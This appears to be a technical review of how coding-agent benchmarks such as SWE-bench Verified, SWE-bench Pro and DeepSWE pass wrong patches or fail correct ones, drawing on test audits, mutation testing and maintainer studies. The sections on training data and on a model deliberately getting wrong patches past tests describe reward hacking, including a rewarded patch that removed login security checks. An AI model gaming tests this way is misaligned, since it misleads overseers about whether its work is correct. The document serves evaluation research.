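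UTBoost found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in Verified. Within those tasks, 170 of 599 passing patches on Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 on Verified (15.7%) were wrong. These percentages exclude passing patches for tasks where the search found no weak tests. For the SWE-ABS study, Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on all 11,041 passing patches from thirty leading agents on Verified, and the tests rejected 105, about 1%. That is closer to a benchmark-wide figure, but it counts only faults covered by the tests GPT-4o wrote.

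The UTBoost project also found wrong labels caused by log parsing rather than weak tests. The script that reads SWE-bench's logs was written for Django results that each fit on one line. When a result ran over two lines, the script recorded a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. A corrected script exposed 64 wrongly passed patches on Lite and 79 on Verified. An evaluator can catch such errors by reading raw logs, without judging any code.

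Existing tests can also reveal wrong passes, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran every test file in each repository. After they removed flaky tests and checks of things like trailing whitespace, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference fix passed. One patch changed how Django encodes session data, and a test in an unedited file showed that the matching decoder could no longer read the result. This check needs only computer time, and its results are hard to dispute.

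Wang and colleagues then built a tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences that no developer had tested. It works in four steps:

1. It traces calls to find functions that existing tests call directly and that lead to the patched code. It keeps at most ten.
2. It shows a language model both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how a test reaches each function.
3. It asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
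4. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and drops any test whose result on the passing version is unstable.

The tool found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches, but a difference isn't necessarily a fault. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for the algebra library SymPy, which in one mode was rejecting valid points with the message that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. The patch switched the check off in that mode, so SymPy then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. In one undecided case, a figure was saved and reloaded in the plotting library Matplotlib. The figure lost its link to the drawing canvas with the agent's patch and kept it with the reference fix, but the issue didn't specify which should happen.

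The headline estimate applies the sample's rate of 22 wrong patches in 77 to all 260 differing patches, which gives about 74 wrong ones. Another 23 patches failed the full developer suite but did not show up in PatchDiff, bringing the total to about 97 of 877, or 11%. This estimate treats every undecided patch as acceptable. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

### Strengthening a suite with wrong patches

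SWE-ABS improves the tests for each task before looking at any agent's patch. Its first stage deals mainly with coverage gaps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, and writes additional tests.
2. A second prompt asks the model to loosen any test that is too closely tied to the reference fix, for example one that demands an exact error message or an order that the issue doesn't require.
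3. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class.
4. The model writes more tests for any of those lines that the suite hasn't run yet.

In the second stage, a model writes up to two mutants per task, which are plausible but wrong versions of the fix that still pass the original tests. Three model judgements decide by majority vote whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference fix. If a wrong mutant also passes the strengthened suite, the model adds a test that the reference fix passes and the mutant fails. One mutant, for a file reader in the astronomy library Astropy, accepted the missing-data marker as "NO" or "no" but not as "No". The original tests covered only the first two spellings.

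The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Most of the effect came from asking for more tests. The initial generated tests caught at least one patch on 190 tasks. Targeting unexecuted lines raised this to 198 tasks, and the mutants raised it to 251. Tests that run the code but check too little of its behavior therefore seem to be a bigger problem than code the tests never run.

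These rejections would be worthless if the new tests also failed correct alternatives. SWE-ABS loosens tests and requires that the reference fix pass them. It also uses any mutants that turn out to behave just like the reference fix, and the model relaxes a test if one of these equivalent mutants fails it. The three-way vote on equivalence agreed with human judgement for 98 of 100 sampled mutants. But this safeguard looks weak, because the prompt asks for wrong patches and produces equivalent ones only by accident. The paper's example of an equivalent mutant differs from the reference fix only by a missing comment, so even a test that rejects correct alternatives would accept it.

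Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 still had new tests tied to details of the reference fix. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the reference fix happened to shorten a printed value to 42 characters, and a new test required every patch to do the same. The researchers corrected these tests by hand before computing the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. They report the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure the share of correct patches that the new tests would reject.

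### Why the estimates differ

A newer audit, *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines patches one at a time and takes its requirements from the task's text. A GPT-5.5 agent split each task into separate requirements, looked for ones that a passing patch might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference fix passed it and the patch failed it. A second agent then checked against the task's text, without relying on the reference fix, that the task required the tested behavior. Of 4,487 passing patches on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed such a test.

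The table compares the audits. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the false-pass rate α assuming that every patch that failed the original tests was wrong.

| Audit | Benchmark | Passing patches | Share of passes judged wrong | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, run by Yu and colleagues | Verified | 11,041 | 1.0% | 3% |
| Full developer suite, Wang and colleagues | Verified | 877 | 7.8% | 10% |
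| PatchDiff and inspection, Wang and colleagues | Verified | 877 | 11% (estimate) | 14% |
| SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues | Verified | 11,041 | 19.8% | 36% |
| TestJack, Yao and colleagues | Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 24% |
| TestJack, Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 24% |
| TestJack, Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 27% |

TestJack's three results look very different as shares of passes but nearly the same as false-pass rates. On Verified, 61 passes were wrong and 195 attempts failed, so α is 61/256, or 24%. On Pro, 219 passes were wrong and 711 attempts failed, which again gives 24%. By this measure the tests of the two benchmarks are about equally good at stopping wrong patches, and passes on Pro are less trustworthy mainly because agents get more of its tasks wrong. (If some of the failing patches were correct, α would be higher. With half of Verified's 195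 failures correct, it would be 38%.)

The number of wrong patches found also depends on how much effort goes into the search. GPT-4o wrote UTBoost's tests and GPT-5 wrote those of SWE-ABS, which also had mutants to work from. TestJack could inspect each patch for likely mistakes. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on DeepSWE and two small benchmarks, its tests caught only 9.9% of the patches that TestJack had refuted. TestJack's search was the stronger one, but it had not refuted about half of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected.

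The remaining differences come from what the auditors require of a patch. Yao and colleagues divide the untested behavior of a reference fix into behavior the task states, behavior it implies, and incidental behavior, such as the 42-character limit. A correct patch must have the stated behavior and can ignore the incidental behavior, but whether it must have the implied behavior is debatable. If most models skip an implied requirement, TestJack treats this as a flaw in the task and doesn't count the patch as wrong. This rule can excuse a mistake that many models share. On Verified and Pro, only one model supplied patches, so under the rule as described, an implied requirement that the model always skipped would never count against it. Those two figures are therefore probably underestimates.

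Estimates of how often DeepSWE's tests pass wrong patches depend heavily on which differences from the reference fix count as faults. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran 1,344 passing patches from the benchmark's leaderboard alongside the reference fix. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different answer on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to TestJack's 43.5%. Two models then screened the differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter model review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344, which Rajan presents as a lower bound. The two audits used different versions of the benchmark and different patches, but they seem to have found differences about equally often and disagreed mostly about which ones were faults.

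For Verified, the most defensible estimate seems to be that about 10% of passing changes are wrong. The full developer suite, PatchDiff and TestJack all gave figures close to that, and the 20% from SWE-ABS probably includes some changes that fail only on behavior the tasks don't specify.

Wrong passes make an agent look less overconfident than it is. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex had a 35% success rate on SWE-bench Pro and was overconfident by 38 points. If 29.2% of its passes were wrong and all its failures were real, its success rate would drop to about 25% and its overconfidence would grow to 48 points.

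### What maintainers reject

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass automated tests. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

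The reviewers also assessed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this noise, METR divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 34.9 points below their test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject acceptable AI patches as often as acceptable human ones.

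The 68% figure also shows that a single maintainer's verdict is a noisy label. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automated checks, and project standards may have changed since the original merge. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so minor problems probably caused many of the rejections. But even when METR accepted any patch rated above 80%, the models scored only about half as well as on the tests, so minor problems don't explain the whole gap.

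Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and whether it makes the passing label wrong depends on the event that the agent's confidence refers to:

| Reason for rejection | Event: hidden tests pass | Event: patch is correct | Event: maintainer would merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't fix the issue, or has bugs | Label right | Label wrong | Label wrong |
| Breaks other code | Label right | Label wrong | Label wrong |
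| Poor code quality | Label right | Label right | Label wrong |

Part of the 24-point gap comes from verbose code or ignored conventions, so an evaluator who asks about correctness should not use it as an error rate. The mix of correctness and quality problems also varies by model. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and the change from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved quality.

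### Wrong solutions in training data

Test results also determine which attempts a coding model learns from. In reinforcement learning, passing the tests earns a reward, and developers often build sets of example solutions by keeping only the attempts that passed. Rajan checked 873 passing attempts from SWE-smith, a public training set, by running them beside the reference fixes. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of all attempts) and called most of the others harmless, for example because only the order of the output changed. The share of wrong fixes rises to 10.5% if it includes every patch that either of two model reviewers called wrong. No person labelled any of the cases.

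The same method put the rate of wrong fixes at 5.4% in a second set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a third, Open-SWE-Traces. One rewarded patch removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a login service. Two of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces passed because the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward. As with rescaling, confidence trained on such labels would predict whether a patch passes rather than whether it is correct.

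Rajan also measured how many tasks would accept a wrong patch from a model that was trying to write one. On 49 Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix past the tests on 58% of them. This describes what the tests allow and says little about how often an ordinary attempt is wrong. (A later section covers deliberate tampering.)

The project's failed checks are useful to anyone planning an audit. When the attacking model couldn't see the reference fix, 31% of its supposedly wrong patches were the reference fix. Of the new tests a model wrote to block wrong patches, 62% failed on the reference fix. When a model judge classified a test as blocking a wrong patch, running the test confirmed this in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled.

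### Auditing a sample of passes

The following procedure combines the parts of these audits that held up best.

1. **Write down the event and the standard.** For correctness, decide in advance how to treat behavior that the task only implies.
2. **Draw passing patches at random within each confidence group.** Calibration depends on the success rate in each group, and an overall error rate could hide a concentration of wrong passes at 90% confidence. Spread the sample over many tasks, because patches for one task often share a fault. Estimating α also requires a sample of failing patches.
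3. **Check the existing evidence.** Read the raw logs to confirm that every listed test ran under its right name. Then run the project's full test suite on the patch and on the reference fix, and repeat any test that gives different results.
4. **List the task's requirements before reading the patch.** Mark each one as stated or implied, and note whether a test covers it.
5. **Write tests for the gaps.** Run each one on the unfixed code, the reference fix and the patch. Keep it as evidence only if the reference fix passes and the patch fails every time. Treat a skipped test or a patch that applies only partly as a failed check.
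6. **Have two people judge each difference.** They should work separately, without seeing the agent's confidence, and choose between wrong, acceptable and undecided. A reference fix can have faults of its own, so the task's text should decide.
7. **Mix in patches with known answers.** Merged human patches show how often the reviewers reject good work, and deliberately broken ones show how often they miss a fault.
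8. **Reuse confirmed tests with care.** A test that exposes one patch can be run cheaply on every other patch for the same task, but someone should judge each new failure. When Yao and colleagues skipped that step, their full audit agreed with only 49% of the rejections.
9. **Report the undecided cases separately.** If a random sample of 100 passes contains 8 wrong and 12 undecided patches, the share of wrong passes in the sample lies between 8% and 20%. Sampling error comes on top of that: for the 8 clear cases alone, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%.

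## Using mutation testing to judge whether a test suite is strong enough

Mutation testing lets an evaluator check a test suite before agents attempt the tasks, whereas an audit of passing patches can begin only afterward. The evaluator puts small faults into correct code and counts how many the tests detect. The result is a decent guide to which of two suites for the same code is better, but it doesn't give either suite's false-pass rate.

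### Six mutants of a five-line function

Here is a correct version of the leap-year function:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return year % 400 == 0
    else:
        return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose its tests check that 2023 is not a leap year and that 2024 and 2000 are. Mutation testing then takes five steps:

1. Run the tests on the correct function. They must all pass.
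2. Make mutants, which are copies of the function with one small change each. Most tools follow fixed rules, called mutation operators, such as swapping `==` for `!=` or replacing a condition with `False`.
3. Run the tests on each mutant. If any test fails, the suite has detected (or "killed") that mutant. Otherwise the mutant has survived.
4. Set aside equivalent mutants, which give the same result as the original for every input.
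5. Divide the number of detected mutants by the number that remain. This is the mutation score.

| Line | Change | Result | Years that expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `== 0` becomes `!= 0` | Detected | 2024 |
| 2 | Condition becomes `False` | Survived | 1800, 1900 |
| 3 | `== 0` becomes `!= 0` | Detected | 2000 |
| 3 | `400` becomes `200` | Survived | 1800 |
| 3 | `== 0` becomes `<= 0` | Survived | None (equivalent) |
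| 5 | `== 0` becomes `!= 0` | Detected | 2023, 2024 |

The fifth mutant is equivalent because a remainder after division by 400 is never negative in Python. The tests detected three of the other five, so the score is 60%. Counting the equivalent mutant by mistake would lower it to 50%. The second mutant behaves like the faulty version from earlier, which checks only for divisibility by 4. Adding 1900 to the tests would detect it and raise the score to 80%. Adding 1800 instead would detect both surviving mutants, for a score of 100%.

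A perfect mutation score shows only that the tests catch the faults somebody tried. None of the six mutants changed the divisor in the last line. If it were 2 instead of 4, the function would wrongly call 2022 a leap year but still pass the tests for 2023, 2024, 2000 and 1800.

The original three tests already run every line, so line coverage is 100%. If somebody deleted the assertions so that the tests only called the function, coverage would stay at 100% but the mutation score would drop to zero. Real tests can have a milder form of this weakness. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django fix that makes a paginator return page objects instead of plain lists. The test runs the new code, but it converts each result to a list before comparing the contents, so three wrong variants that return raw data also pass.

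Equivalent mutants take the most effort, because no algorithm can recognize all of them. Some researchers treat every mutant that a project's full suite misses as equivalent, but this doesn't work for judging the full suite itself, because its score would be 100% by definition. Language models can help identify equivalent mutants. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) reports correct decisions on 91% to 95% of mutants from the three most common Java operators, and on 84% to 100% for C. Models fine-tuned for the task did best and plain prompting did worst, so an evaluator who only prompts a chatbot should still read the surviving mutants.

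### Do suites that detect mutants also detect real faults?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and made 230,000 mutants of the classes that the fixes changed. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without the single test that exposed the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with that test should also detect more mutants. It did in 362 of 480 pairs (75%), whereas statement coverage rose in only 222 (46%). Among the 258 pairs with no change in coverage, the suite with the extra test still detected more mutants in 153.

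For 27% of the faults, the tests that exposed them detected no additional mutants. Better mutation operators could have imitated some of these faults, but 63 of them (17% of all faults) had no obvious operator that could imitate them. To fix 37 of those 63, the developers had to rewrite or modify an algorithm. These exceptions are worrying when grading agents, because an agent can also choose the wrong approach to a problem.

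*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) found that coverage predicts a suite's effectiveness less well once suite size is held constant. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites, with between 3 and 3,000 tests each, from the developers' tests of five Java programs. Suites with higher coverage detected many more mutants, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 for statement coverage. Much of this came from size, since a larger suite usually covers more code and detects more faults. Among suites of equal size, the correlation fell from about 0.85 to essentially zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI. More demanding kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness little better. The study measured effectiveness by mutants, so it is evidence against coverage only to the extent that mutants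 resemble real faults.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, applied the same control for size to mutation scores, using 231 of the Java faults from Just's collection and 68 faults in C programs. Mutation score and fault detection correlated at roughly 0.35 to 0.75 across suites of varying size, but at only 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of equal size. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault, and the rest added noise to the score.

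Yet choosing suites by mutation score still helped. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of suites with all suites of the same size. Among faults with a statistically significant improvement, fault detection improved by an average of 11% for Java (138 of 231 faults) and 46% for C (59 of 68).

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, explain much of the apparent conflict. A suite either detects a given fault or it doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score can't reach 1. Under usual assumptions, the highest possible correlation is 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. In the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests expose one particular fault, and a random suite containing a tenth of the tests includes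 at least one of those 23 91% of the time. The observed correlation at that size was 0.31, which is less weak than it looks because the maximum was 0.56. At larger sizes nearly every suite detects the fault, so there is almost no variation in detection to correlate with the score.

Just and Holmes co-wrote the 2020 paper, so it is partly a defense of Just's earlier work, although it also criticizes the method Holmes had used. The point about the ceiling is simple mathematics and seems right. Because of it, the low correlations don't show that mutants are useless, but they aren't evidence of a strong relationship either.

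Chen and colleagues then built suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it covered new code or detected a new mutant. Choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants until no remaining test covered new code. After that, choosing by mutants still added useful tests. Using coverage first and mutants second gave the best fault detection at every step. Chen and colleagues note that Google's mutation testing works in a similar way.

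The dispute about suite size matters less for a benchmark than for testing research, since a suite that detects more faults only because it is larger still gives better labels. A bigger limitation is that these studies compared suites for the same program or fault, so they don't show that a score of 80% on a Django task means the same as 80% on a SymPy task. Just and colleagues left equivalent mutants in their totals and said this was acceptable because they were not interpreting absolute scores.

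### Mutants written by language models

Mutation operators mostly introduce one-line errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the resulting mutants may overrepresent simple arithmetic and logic errors and underrepresent faults in algorithms and data structures. A language model can make larger changes, such as altering a condition together with the value that depends on it. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which mutants generated by language models did substantially better than rule-based ones on a measure of real-bug detection, but compiled less often and included more duplicates.

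Li and colleagues tried both kinds of mutants on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They changed only the functions that the reference fix had edited, or the edited lines if those were outside any function. They generated one set of mutants with 32 operators, making ten attempts per operator. GPT-5-mini wrote the other set, with ten variants per task. They filtered out variants that seemed equivalent and ran each task's tests on the rest.

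| | Operators | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one survivor | 50 (10%) | 380 (76%) |
| Surviving mutants | 209 | 1,915 |
| Agent patches rejected by tests based on the survivors | 38 | 317 |

The first row doesn't compare the two methods fairly. The model saw the tests and was asked for variants likely to pass them, whereas the operators changed the code without regard to the tests. The 10% also looks surprisingly low. In the 211 tasks for which the project produced new tests, the original tests ran only 41% of the lines in the changed code on average, and a mutant on a line that never runs must survive. One of the filters dropped variants with edits outside the parts that the reference fix changed, which may have removed many of these mutants. The study also reports survivors without a comparable total of valid mutants, so neither column gives a mutation score.

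The last row is more informative because it concerns real agents. GPT-5-mini wrote new tests to expose the surviving mutants, and those tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents. That is about 8.5% of the agents' passing patches, close to the roughly 10% from other audits of Verified. Only 12 of the 329 rejections depended on operator mutants alone. In one case, the reference fix changed how Django's `escape()` function formats text and also updated `urlize()`, which reads that text. The original test checked only `escape()`, so a mutant with a fault in `urlize()` survived. The test written to expose that mutant also rejected an agent's patch that had not updated `urlize()`.

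Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the rejected patches and judged them wrong, though they mention one ambiguous rejection. They also ran UTBoost's method with the same model, and it rejected 129 patches. Only 14 of these were among the 329, so each set of tests seems to have missed many wrong patches.

Companies use mutants mainly to improve tests and don't treat the mutation score as an error rate. At Meta, engineers specify a type of fault, and a tool called ACH uses a language model to write mutants of that type and tests that detect them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that 51% of these tests also raised coverage. The rest detected mutants without raising coverage, so judging the tests by coverage alone would have missed their value.

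Mutation scores can also grade tests written by agents. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) has an agent write a test suite from a specification, then scores the suite by the share of mutants it detects. The median task has 67 mutants. A test that fails on every program would detect every mutant, so the benchmark discards tests that fail on the correct program before computing the score. It reports the share of valid tests separately.

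### Why a score of 80% doesn't mean a false-pass rate of 20%

If a suite detects 80% of mutants, it misses 20%, so it is tempting to conclude that it would also pass 20% of an agent's wrong patches. This would be true if the agent's wrong patches were like a random sample of the mutants. In general, the false-pass rate depends on which kinds of mistake the agent makes:

$$\alpha = \sum_k s_k (1 - d_k)$$

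Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the agent's wrong patches that contain a fault of kind *k*, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the share of such faults that the tests detect. The mutation score uses the same detection rates but weights them by the mix of faults in the mutants.

Suppose a test suite detects 90% of simple mistakes and 40% of subtler faults, such as a missed case or a wrong approach. Most of the mutants contain simple mistakes, while most of the agent's wrong patches have subtler faults.

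| Kind of fault | Detection rate | Among 100 mutants | Among 100 wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slip | 90% | 80, of which 72 detected | 20, of which 18 detected |
| Subtler fault | 40% | 20, of which 8 detected | 80, of which 32 detected |
| Total detected | | 80 | 50 |

The mutation score is 80%, but the false-pass rate is 50%. Suppose the agent submits 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. The tests pass all 60 and half of the 40 wrong ones, for 80 passes. An evaluator who assumed a false-pass rate of 20%, based on the mutation score, would conclude that 75 patches were correct, since 75 plus a fifth of the other 25 is 80. If the agent had accurately reported 60% confidence, it would then seem underconfident by 15 points.

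Agents' mistakes may be harder to detect than operator mutants. Agents can run a project's existing tests while they work and fix whatever those tests expose, so the faults left in their patches are more likely to be ones that the tests miss. When Yu and colleagues classified 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed their stronger ones, they found 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes and only one off-by-one error. This evidence is inconclusive because the sample excludes every wrong patch that the original tests caught.

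The source of a fault can affect how easy it is to detect. Andrews and two co-authors (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than either. An agent's faults could also be easier to detect. A weak agent whose patches often crash might have a false-pass rate well below 20% on the same suite.

An evaluator can check whether mutants resemble agents' mistakes by using wrong patches from an earlier audit, including some that the original tests rejected. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) lists suitable measures, such as whether the tests that expose a real bug also detect the mutants made to imitate it. Chen and colleagues propose another measure, probabilistic coupling, which is the share of the tests detecting a mutant that also detect the real fault. If four tests detect the mutant and three of those expose the agent's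 mistake, the coupling is 75%. Low values for every mutant would mean that none of them closely resembles that mistake.

### Screening tasks and grouping results by suite strength

To measure a task's suite before any agent attempts it:

1. **Run the full grader on the reference fix several times.** Use both the evaluation tests and the regression tests, and investigate any test that fails or changes its result. TestSuiteBench uses three runs.
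2. **Make mutants only where the reference fix changed the code.** A score for the whole repository would mostly describe code that has nothing to do with the task. Use the lines that the reference fix changed, or the functions around them, and don't rely on the lines that an agent changed, since the agent may have missed a function that needed an update.
3. **Include larger faults.** Undoing one part of the reference fix at a time imitates an incomplete repair. A language model can add plausible mistakes, but it shouldn't see the tests if the result is to be a score.
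4. **Remove duplicates and invalid mutants.** Exclude mutants that don't compile, and rerun any that stopped because of an environment error.
5. **Read the survivors.** Mark each as equivalent, wrong or undecided, and compute the score with the undecided mutants both included and excluded.

A small fix may allow only a few distinct mutants. If a suite detects 16 out of 20, its score is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Even this interval treats the mutants as independent, when one missing test can let several similar mutants survive. A strict cut-off at 80% would be partly arbitrary for such a task, so the number of mutants should appear beside the score.

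None of these studies establishes a threshold for admitting a task. Papadakis and colleagues found larger gains among the top 10% of suites than among the top 25%, which is a reason to set a high one. The evaluator should set the threshold before looking at any agent's results, because a threshold chosen afterwards could make a favored agent look better. The evaluator can also use a surviving mutant that clearly violates the task to write a new test, which might save a task that would otherwise fall below the threshold. Dropping tasks with weak suites takes less work, but it may change the mix of projects and difficulty.

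If the weak tasks stay in, the evaluation can report calibration separately for tasks above and below the threshold. Suppose an agent gives 80% confidence on average in both groups:

| | Strong suites | Weak suites | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pass rate | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 5 points | 12.5 points |

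The agent might look better on weak suites because those suites pass more of its wrong patches, or because their tasks are easier. The evaluator can test these explanations by auditing a random sample of passes from each group. If wrong passes account for the 15-point difference in pass rates, the strong suites give the better estimate of the agent's overconfidence.

Even that figure could be too high, because an overspecified test can detect nearly every mutant and still reject some correct patches.

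## Finding out how often tests fail correct changes

Developers wrote most hidden tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that solves the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, they probably reject around one correct change in ten. Many published figures are much higher because they count flawed tasks instead of rejected changes, and often cover only tasks that agents keep failing.

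### How a test comes to demand one particular fix

OpenAI gives two examples in its February 2026 audit of Verified. In one, the issue is a request for pyreverse, a diagram tool that comes with the code checker pylint, to read Python's type hints. The developer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the issue, and the hidden test file imports that function by name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, the import fails, the test file doesn't load, and every test in it counts as failed.

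In the other example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems with `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), and its tests cover all three. The task's text describes only one of them, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

Tests that require exact wording cause similar failures. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) describe an Astropy issue that asks for an error telling the user which required columns are missing, but the test compares the whole message with one fixed sentence. They read all 500 Verified tasks and their discussions, and found 68 (13.6%) in which the pull request didn't match the issue. In 12 of these, the pull request resolved several issues but the task mentioned only one. In 16 of the 68, the developer's own fix was incomplete, which could let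 incomplete patches pass rather than make correct ones fail.

A test can fairly require some details that the task never states. For example, a competent developer would look at how neighboring functions report errors and do the same. The auditor therefore has to decide whether the task and the repository together determine a detail, and people disagree about these decisions.

Required names are the easiest case to find automatically. A name can cause a false fail only if the fix defines it and the tests use it, or the other way round, so a script can list the candidates by comparing the two patches. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) applied this rule to 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks and found at least one such name in 66. (SWE-bench Pro adds required names to the task's text for this reason.)

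### OpenAI's two audits

For the February audit, OpenAI picked the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of one implementation, as in the pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked functionality that the task didn't describe, as in the SymPy example. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

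The 59.4% (82 tasks) applies to tasks that one model kept failing. If none of the other 362 tasks had such a flaw, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16%. If 5% did, it would be 20%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* screened all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Agents with access to the repository then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarized the result as about 30% and withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Neither review included the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so both counts could be too low.

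Some of these flaws, such as low test coverage, cause false passes. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, low coverage was the problem the engineers named most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Subtracting the 9.4% from the engineers' total leaves roughly 25% of tasks whose main problem was an overly strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading instruction.

OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*), so an evaluator can't just drop the broken ones. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark, provides a partial list. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), the makers of the repaired version collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102, including 75 with overly narrow tests.

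Even a perfect count of flawed tasks would not give the false-fail rate β, because an overspecified test rejects only the correct changes that make a different choice from the one it requires. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) distinguishes the two measures for the tests added by SWE-ABS. Suppose 23 of 100 tasks have an overspecified test and an agent solves all 100 correctly. If the agent makes the required choice on 12 of the 23, the tests reject the other 11 changes and β is 11%.

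Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, tried to measure directly how often tests fail correct patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (May 2026), Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge the patches. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The corresponding rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve had an interest in this comparison, and its 0.3% is hard to reconcile with TestJack's finding that 43.5% of passing patches on DeepSWE were wrong.

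### A four-point scale for overspecified tests

Aggarwal and Hu tested whether language models could find overspecified tests without an expensive expert review. They asked the models to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The models then had to judge whether every correct fix these developers wrote would pass the evaluation tests.

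| Score | What the evaluation tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behavior that the task describes, almost word for word | `clear()` leaves items in a queue, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | The task says 2.5 should round to 3, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | One of several valid results | The task asks for a clear error, and the test requires one exact message |
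| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | The test calls a private function that the task never mentions |

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each task using only its text and tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models gave it a 3 or 4.

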